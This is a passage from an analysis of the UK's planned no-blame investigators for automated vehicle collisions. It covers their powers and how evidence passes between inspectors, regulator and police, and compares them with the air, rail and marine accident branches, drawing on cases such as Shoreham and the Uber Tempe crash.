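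Even if inspectors were completely barred from passing evidence to the regulator, the underlying facts would not be secret, because the regulator could still obtain the same sensor log from the company. The department expects each body to collect its own evidence, but it also wants inspectors to avoid asking a company for data that the regulator already holds. Evidence could then pass from the regulator to the inspectors but not back, and companies may need convincing that it works this way in practice.

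### An example: a taxi injures a cyclist

Suppose a van pulls out in front of a driverless taxi, and the taxi swerves and breaks a cyclist's leg. The police arrive first and suspect the van driver of careless driving, so they close the road, take the taxi away as evidence and arrange to interview him. The regulator sends the ASDE an information notice to find out whether the taxi committed a traffic infraction.

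The inspector wants to know why the software made the taxi swerve. She uses section 63 to demand the taxi's data and to order the company not to alter the taxi's memory remotely. She uses section 67 to require the police to let her examine the taxi and speak to the van driver before they do. He admits that he was reading a message. She cannot volunteer this to the police, who will have to get it from him themselves or look for other evidence, such as his phone records.

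The inspector then discovers that a garage had refitted one of the taxi's sensors slightly out of line, so the software placed the cyclist a metre too far away. She can report this and add that the garage skipped a recalibration, but she cannot call the garage negligent in her report. She recommends that the ASDE make its cars check their sensors after every repair and that the department test for this before authorising a vehicle, though neither has to comply.

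If the inspector publishes the report, the regulator can read it like anyone else and then demand the repair records from the ASDE. Regulations determine whether the cyclist's lawyers can rely on the report in a compensation claim.

The inspector, the police and the regulator could disagree over access to the sensor. The police may need it for a prosecution, and the regulator may want to run its own tests. Section 74 allows an inspector to use reasonable force when examining an item, which might leave little for anyone else to test. Section 67 puts the inspector in a strong position against the police, but Chapter 2 has no rule on whether the inspector or the regulator examines an item first. The three bodies would be wise to agree on joint testing in advance.

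### The Old Kent Road collision

A collision in London shows the limits of the inspectors' powers. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into...*, reports that a Waymo car hit a motorcycle on the Old Kent Road late on 27 June 2026. The car was leaving a queue of traffic to turn right into Marcia Street, and the motorcycle was coming the other way. After a photograph appeared online, many people took the crash as proof that driverless cars are dangerous.

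Waymo told O'Malley that an "autonomous specialist", its term for a safety driver, was driving the car manually. It said the collision happened at low speed, and that the motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards and declined an ambulance. O'Malley understands that the car had been driving itself along the road, and that the driver took over while it was stationary and then pulled out. Waymo said it was cooperating with "local authorities" but did not name them, and O'Malley cites no police account. The only public evidence that a person was driving is therefore Waymo's own statement, which some people doubted at the time.

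The car's logs should resolve the question, and an inspector could demand them, but there were no inspectors in June 2026. Even if section 62 had been in force, it would not have covered this collision. The collision happened on a road and involved actual or potential damage, but the car was not an authorised automated vehicle. Nobody could yet obtain an authorisation because the Statement of Safety Principles was still a draft, published by the Department for Transport ten days before the crash.

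If the car had been authorised, an inspector could have investigated the crash even though a person was driving.

The gap affects every trial vehicle without an authorisation, including those in the pilot passenger services. Section 62 lets ministers remove kinds of incident from the inspectors' scope but not add unauthorised vehicles to it, so closing the gap would probably require a new Act. Under section 72, inspectors could help the police with a trial crash if they thought this would make authorised vehicles safer, but they could not use their compulsory powers. This is a weakness because the department has asked what it can learn from British pilots, and the software will have the least exposure to British roads during the early ones.

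### Questions the government has not settled

The Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence included 18 questions about incident investigation. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), whose law firm, DAC Beachcroft, responded to it, counted it as the fourth call for evidence on implementing the Act since the previous summer. The government has not yet published its response, so respondents' overall views on the inspectors are not yet public.

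The department starts from the view that sections 60 and 61 already limit the inspectors' powers to safety purposes. It asked whether practice in other industries suggests further limits, and whether inspectors should be restricted in what they can keep after an investigation, to protect personal or commercial interests. A developer might reasonably worry about a government office holding copies of its source code indefinitely, but deleting everything at the end of a case would make it harder to spot the same fault in a later crash.

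The department is also considering external oversight of the inspectors. It suggests that a body like the inspectorate that assesses police forces and fire and rescue services could maintain public trust and keep inspectors to their no-blame purpose. The case for oversight is strongest for searches without a warrant, where the inspector alone decides what is urgent. But if a reviewer could reopen an inspector's findings, companies and ministers could lobby the reviewer. Limiting reviews to how inspectors use their powers would avoid most of that risk.

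Finding specialist skills may be the hardest practical problem. Inspectors will need to interpret sensor logs and machine-learning software, and the department expects them to call on engineers, data analysts and police forensic collision investigators. Regulations under section 69 could let an inspector appoint outside experts and give them an inspector's powers. Many of the people who understand these systems best work for the companies that build them, or for their competitors, so rules on conflicts of interest seem essential. The department has asked about "commercial considerations" in appointing experts. Regulations under section 75 could let the Secretary of State recover the costs of investigations from other people, which could include the industry.

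Inspectors may have trouble obtaining vehicle data that a manufacturer stores outside the UK. The department gives this as an example of when they might need their compulsory powers, but it also asked what mechanisms could make the evidence available, which suggests it doubts those powers are enough. Section 63 applies to "a person" and does not mention people overseas, whereas the regulator's notices can expressly name workers with no other connection to the UK. One solution would be to use section 70 to require every ASDE to send inspectors a standard set of data after a serious crash, wherever it stores the data. A company that wanted to keep its British authorisation would have a strong reason to comply.

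## Comparison with air, rail and marine accident investigation

No-blame investigation rests on two ideas. People speak more freely when nobody can use their words to punish them, and accidents usually have causes beyond the last person's mistake. A pilot may pull the wrong lever because the designer put two similar levers side by side. Dismissing the pilot leaves the same levers in place for the next crew, and a pilot who fears dismissal may never mention them.

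The Department for Transport intends to model the automated vehicle inspectors on the existing Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) and Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). The inspectors have broadly similar powers to gather evidence, but regulations would still have to add most of the duties and safeguards that accompany those powers in the three branches.

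### Annex 13 and the older branches

Britain has had a dedicated air accident investigator since 1915, as the Court of Appeal's *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* (2014) records. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, obliges the state where an aircraft crashes to hold an inquiry, and Annex 13 sets out the procedure. The inquiry's sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

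Paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 protects investigators' records, including witness statements, medical information, cockpit voice and image recordings, and the investigators' own opinions. A state may release them for a purpose other than the investigation only if its judicial authorities decide that the benefit outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones. The reason, according to a note to the paragraph, is that witnesses may stop talking openly if their statements end up in disciplinary or criminal proceedings, which would harm flight safety.

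Disasters led to the other two branches. The government set up the MAIB in 1989, two years after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. RAIB followed the Ladbroke Grove collision of October 1999, a head-on crash between two trains outside Paddington station that killed 31 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended an independent rail investigator, Parliament provided for one in the *Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003*, and RAIB began work in October 2005.

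| | AAIB | RAIB | MAIB | Automated vehicle inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to investigate | Accidents and serious incidents, with some exceptions | Serious accidents | Very serious casualties on certain UK ships | None |
| Main regulator in the same field | Outside the department | Outside the department | An agency of the department | Probably two agencies of the department |
| Release of witness statements to police | Only by court order | Only by court order | Only by court order | An offence unless legislation authorises it or the provider consents |
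| Use of report in a civil claim | Admissible | Probably admissible | Only with a court's permission (2012 rules) | Left to regulations |
| Duty on those who receive recommendations | Reply within 90 days | Consider, and act where appropriate | Reply with a plan or reasons (2012 rules) | None unless regulations create one |

The AAIB and MAIB also work under international treaties, the AAIB under Annex 13 and the MAIB under the International Maritime Organization's similar casualty investigation code. No treaty covers the investigation of road collisions. A future minister could weaken the protection of automated vehicle witnesses through new regulations alone, and would face no complaint from other states.

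### The duty to investigate

RAIB must investigate every serious accident. *The Railways (Accident Investigation and Reporting) Regulations 2005* define a serious accident as a collision or derailment with an obvious impact on safety management or regulation, including one that kills somebody, seriously injures five people or causes at least €2 million of damage. The MAIB's duty is narrower. Under *The Merchant Shipping (Accident Reporting and Investigation) Regulations 2026*, its Chief Inspector must investigate an accident that causes a death, the total loss of a ship or severe environmental damage if it involves a UK ship that the international code covers. The Chief Inspector may decide whether to investigate other accidents.

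An automated vehicle inspector may always choose whether to investigate. Some discretion is sensible, because a minor bump in a car park could fall within the Act's definition of a relevant incident. But an inspector could also decline to investigate a death, including one that might embarrass the department. The marine regulations contain a partial safeguard that would be easy to copy. They require the Chief Inspector to record any decision not to investigate and to publish reasons for abandoning an investigation.

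Investigators also need to know when accidents happen. Railway companies must report the most serious types immediately, others within three working days, and a third group in a monthly list. Failure to report is an offence. A ship's master and owner must notify the MAIB as soon as possible, and must preserve charts, logs and electronic records while it decides whether to investigate. They must also stop the voyage data recorder, a ship's equivalent of a flight recorder, from overwriting its data. The duty to preserve records lapses after 30 days if the Chief Inspector has not announced an investigation.

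The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves incident reporting to regulations. An automatic duty to preserve data would be particularly useful because a car may overwrite its data before an inspector learns of a near miss and orders the company to preserve it.

### Independence from ministers and regulators

All three branches are units of the Department for Transport, so placing the new inspectors there would not be unusual. But the main aviation and rail regulators, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office of Rail and Road, are outside the department. Marine investigation is the closer precedent, because the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which regulates shipping, belongs to the same department as the MAIB. The law firm WFW notes that the MAIB has nonetheless criticised the agency.

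The older branches have firmer legal support when they do this. The rail regulations require RAIB to conduct every investigation in a way that does not undermine its independence. An EU regulation that Britain kept after Brexit forbids the AAIB from taking instructions from anyone about an investigation. Each branch also has a chief inspector, who can defend a difficult finding in public. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not require a chief inspector, and the service could legally consist of one civil servant.

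Governments do not always keep investigators and regulators apart. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which the department cites as another example of no-blame investigation, is due to become a distinct unit within the Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator. A similar merger of the inspectors and the in-use regulator would be hard to reconcile with the planned barrier between them.

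### Witnesses and recordings after Shoreham

On 22 August 2015 a vintage Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto the A27 during an air show at Shoreham in West Sussex, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. Sussex Police first tried to get material the AAIB had gathered by seeking a production order from the Crown Court, which police commonly use to obtain confidential material. They dropped the attempt because only the High Court could release AAIB records.

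The High Court's decision in *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016) appears to have been the first on such a request in England and Wales. Mr Justice Singh thought it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly order the release of statements made to the AAIB, because disclosure would deter future witnesses from being frank. It would also be unfair, because the AAIB can compel people to answer and has no clear practice of cautioning them first. The police could still interview the pilot themselves, and had apparently done so.

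The court also refused to release reports on test flights and on the aircraft's mechanical condition, but it released film from cameras in the cockpit. The cameras had been installed voluntarily, for leisure and private commercial reasons, so the judge doubted that disclosure would discourage other pilots from fitting cameras. The film was valuable to the police as a direct record of the flight.

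A jury acquitted Hill of manslaughter in 2019 after watching the film in open court. The coroner then asked for the film and the experts' evidence about it, to assess a new theory that a lack of oxygen to the brain had impaired him. Hill and some of the bereaved families supported her. The High Court refused her request in 2022 even though the film had already been shown in public, according to the UK Inquest Law Blog's *A Coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation*. The court found a stronger public interest in disclosure for a criminal trial than for an inquest, and no credible evidence that the AAIB's work was incomplete.

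Protection in aviation is strong but not absolute, and a senior court decides its limits. The protection also depends on the police respecting the court's conditions. In the 2022 case, the High Court recorded that Sussex Police had kept copies of the film after returning it. The force accepted that this was a serious breach of the 2016 order.

Automated vehicle inspectors' files do not yet have equivalent protection. Other enactments override section 73 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, so police might succeed with the kind of production order that Sussex Police had to abandon. Regulations could prevent this by requiring every request to go to the High Court and setting a balancing test. Singh's point about fairness is especially relevant because an inspector can insist on questioning a suspect before the police do.

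The aviation rules on recordings fit driverless vehicles less well. They protect pilots' privacy so that pilots are not discouraged from speaking in an emergency. A driverless taxi has no pilot, and the regulator can get its sensor logs from the company anyway. Protection matters more for interviews with engineers and recordings of the staff who assist vehicles remotely.

### Reports in civil claims

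The leading case on the use of a finished report in court arose from the crash of a Tiger Moth biplane in May 2011. The passenger, Orlando Rogers, died, and his mother and sister sued the pilot, Scott Hoyle. They relied on an AAIB report which concluded that Hoyle had flown a loop too low to recover from the spin that followed, and that he lacked the training to recover from a spin. Hoyle denied flying a loop and asked the courts to exclude the report.

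HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014), a law firm's briefing, sets out his three arguments. The first was that an old rule against using one court's findings as evidence in another case should also apply to the AAIB's findings. The second was that the report did not meet the procedural requirements for expert evidence. The third was that using reports in this way would make witnesses less open with investigators. The Department for Transport and the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, joined the case to support the third.

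The Court of Appeal rejected all three. The AAIB was giving expert opinions, not acting as a court, and the procedural requirements applied only to experts instructed for the litigation. Gaps in the report, such as the absence of verbatim witness evidence, affected how much weight a judge should give it. The judges were also unpersuaded about the harm to investigations, since claimants had long based cases on published AAIB reports without any obvious effect on the branch's work. They stressed that a report is not conclusive proof and does not shift the burden of proof.

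Shipping has a stricter rule, because under 2012 regulations a party needed a court's permission to use an MAIB report in proceedings about liability. In the *Ocean Prefect* case, a judge did not allow a report to be used in an arbitration over a shipping accident, because of the public interest in future investigations and the possible effect on relations with other states (TG Chambers' *Marine Accident Investigation Branch safety report not admissible into arbitration* (2019)). American law goes further and bars the use of reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, in civil claims for damages.

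Ministers can choose any of these models for automated vehicles. One argument for admitting reports is that an injured cyclist would struggle to pay for an expert analysis of a company's software. But the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 generally makes the vehicle's insurer compensate people injured when it causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Many arguments over fault will therefore be between companies that can afford their own experts, so the marine rule might protect candour without disadvantaging victims much.

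### What happens to recommendations

None of the branches can order anyone to adopt a safety recommendation, but recipients cannot ignore one. *The Railways (Accident Investigation and Reporting) Regulations 2005* require recipients to consider a recommendation and, where appropriate, act on it. In aviation, they have 90 days to tell the investigators what they have done or plan to do, or why they will do nothing. The 2012 marine rules required recipients to provide a plan and timetable or an explanation.

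A duty to reply leaves the decision with the company or agency that has to pay for the change, but lets the investigator publish the reply if it is poor. Ministers could create the same duty for automated vehicles in regulations on follow-up, and it is hard to see a good objection.

### Whether the model suits roads

An obvious objection to using this model for roads is the number of collisions. RAIB (2026) received 488 notifications in 2025, carried out 54 preliminary examinations and began 16 full investigations. Its reports took nearly a year on average to publish. In the same year, 29,918 people were killed or seriously injured on Britain's roads, including 1,538 who died, according to Highways' *Official figures show patchy progress on road safety*. If authorised vehicles were involved in 1% of those cases, that would be about 300 people a year. Inspectors working at RAIB's pace could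 examine only a small fraction of the collisions.

This will not be a serious problem for the first few years, when fleets will be small. Later, inspectors will have to choose the cases they might learn from, which is an argument against copying the rail duty in full. A duty to investigate deaths in which the self-driving feature was engaged might be manageable for longer.

Roads also have a different culture of investigation. The police usually lead after a serious collision, mainly to establish whether somebody committed an offence. The people involved in the collision are often members of the public with no training in safety reporting and no professional reason to trust an inspector. In an air accident, most of the important witnesses work in an industry that has practised no-blame investigation for decades.

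Bereaved families may want someone named and convicted, and a report that does neither can seem to protect the company. The Shoreham families who backed the coroner were asking for more scrutiny after a full AAIB investigation and a criminal trial. Prosecutors can still act on evidence that the police collect separately, which is the usual answer to this concern, but it is less reassuring when the evidence is in software that the police lack the skills to analyse. An inspector might understand why a car killed someone but be unable to show the police the basis for that conclusion.

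But existing methods do not yield enough lessons either. PACTS's *Learning From Road Fatalities to Save Lives* (2024) identified significant gaps in how the UK learns from road deaths. Such gaps could do more harm with automated vehicles, because one fault can recur across a fleet. The lessons are also easier to apply, since a software update reaches every car, while a lesson from one human driver's crash is hard to pass on to millions of other drivers.

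The NTSB's investigation of a death in Tempe, Arizona, shows the value of looking for wider causes. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber.

The NTSB's 2019 report also blamed the driver's inattention, but it found other failings. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its software kept changing its classification of her and discarding its record of her previous movements, so it could not predict her path. The developers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and supervised its safety drivers poorly.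 The NTSB criticised Arizona's oversight and recommended that the federal regulator make companies submit safety assessments.

A conviction alone would not have corrected any of this. But a report that names a distracted driver as the probable cause is not fully "no-blame". British inspectors are barred from giving opinions about blame, so their reports may be more guarded.

More recently, in January 2026, the NTSB opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The local school district had counted about 20 cases, some of them after Waymo changed its software to fix the problem. Nobody was hurt, but together the violations pointed to a weakness in the software and in Waymo's first attempt to correct it. British inspectors could investigate a similar pattern.

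### The Road Safety Investigation Branch

The government once planned a no-blame investigator for all road traffic. On 29 June 2022 it announced a Road Safety Investigation Branch that would examine how and why collisions happen and recommend improvements, according to the Victims' Commissioner's *Baroness Newlove requests update on proposed new body to improve road safety*. The original proposal included self-driving vehicles and e-scooters.

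By January 2024 ministers had dropped the wider branch and kept only the part for automated vehicles. In *Letter from Minister for Roads and Local Transport*, Opperman (2024) attributed this to a need to focus on future technologies. As a result, Parliament created investigators for vehicles that were not yet on sale but none for conventional vehicles, which were involved in almost every road death.

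The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* (2026), published in January, revived the branch as a "data-led" body. The branch will look for patterns across police collision records, detailed crash studies and other linked data, because the department considers it impractical to investigate every collision in depth. The strategy does not commit the branch to sending a team to each serious crash, so in that respect the automated vehicle inspectors will be more like the AAIB than the branch will.

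Progress since then has been slow. Greenwood (2026), in *Road Safety Investigation Branch*, told Parliament on 8 June that the department had not decided how the branch would operate and had commissioned a study of possible frameworks, due by the end of that month. At the end of July the department could not give Highways a launch date, but said it planned to start consulting road safety groups in the autumn.

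None of these announcements settles whether the automated vehicle inspectors will sit within the branch. Sharing analysts and collision data would make sense, particularly while there are few automated vehicles, and would help the inspectors compare those vehicles with ordinary traffic. But confidentiality would be difficult, because the branch is meant to link data from many organisations and the inspectors must keep their evidence from most of them. If the two merge, the inspectors will need separate files and a chief inspector who controls access to them.
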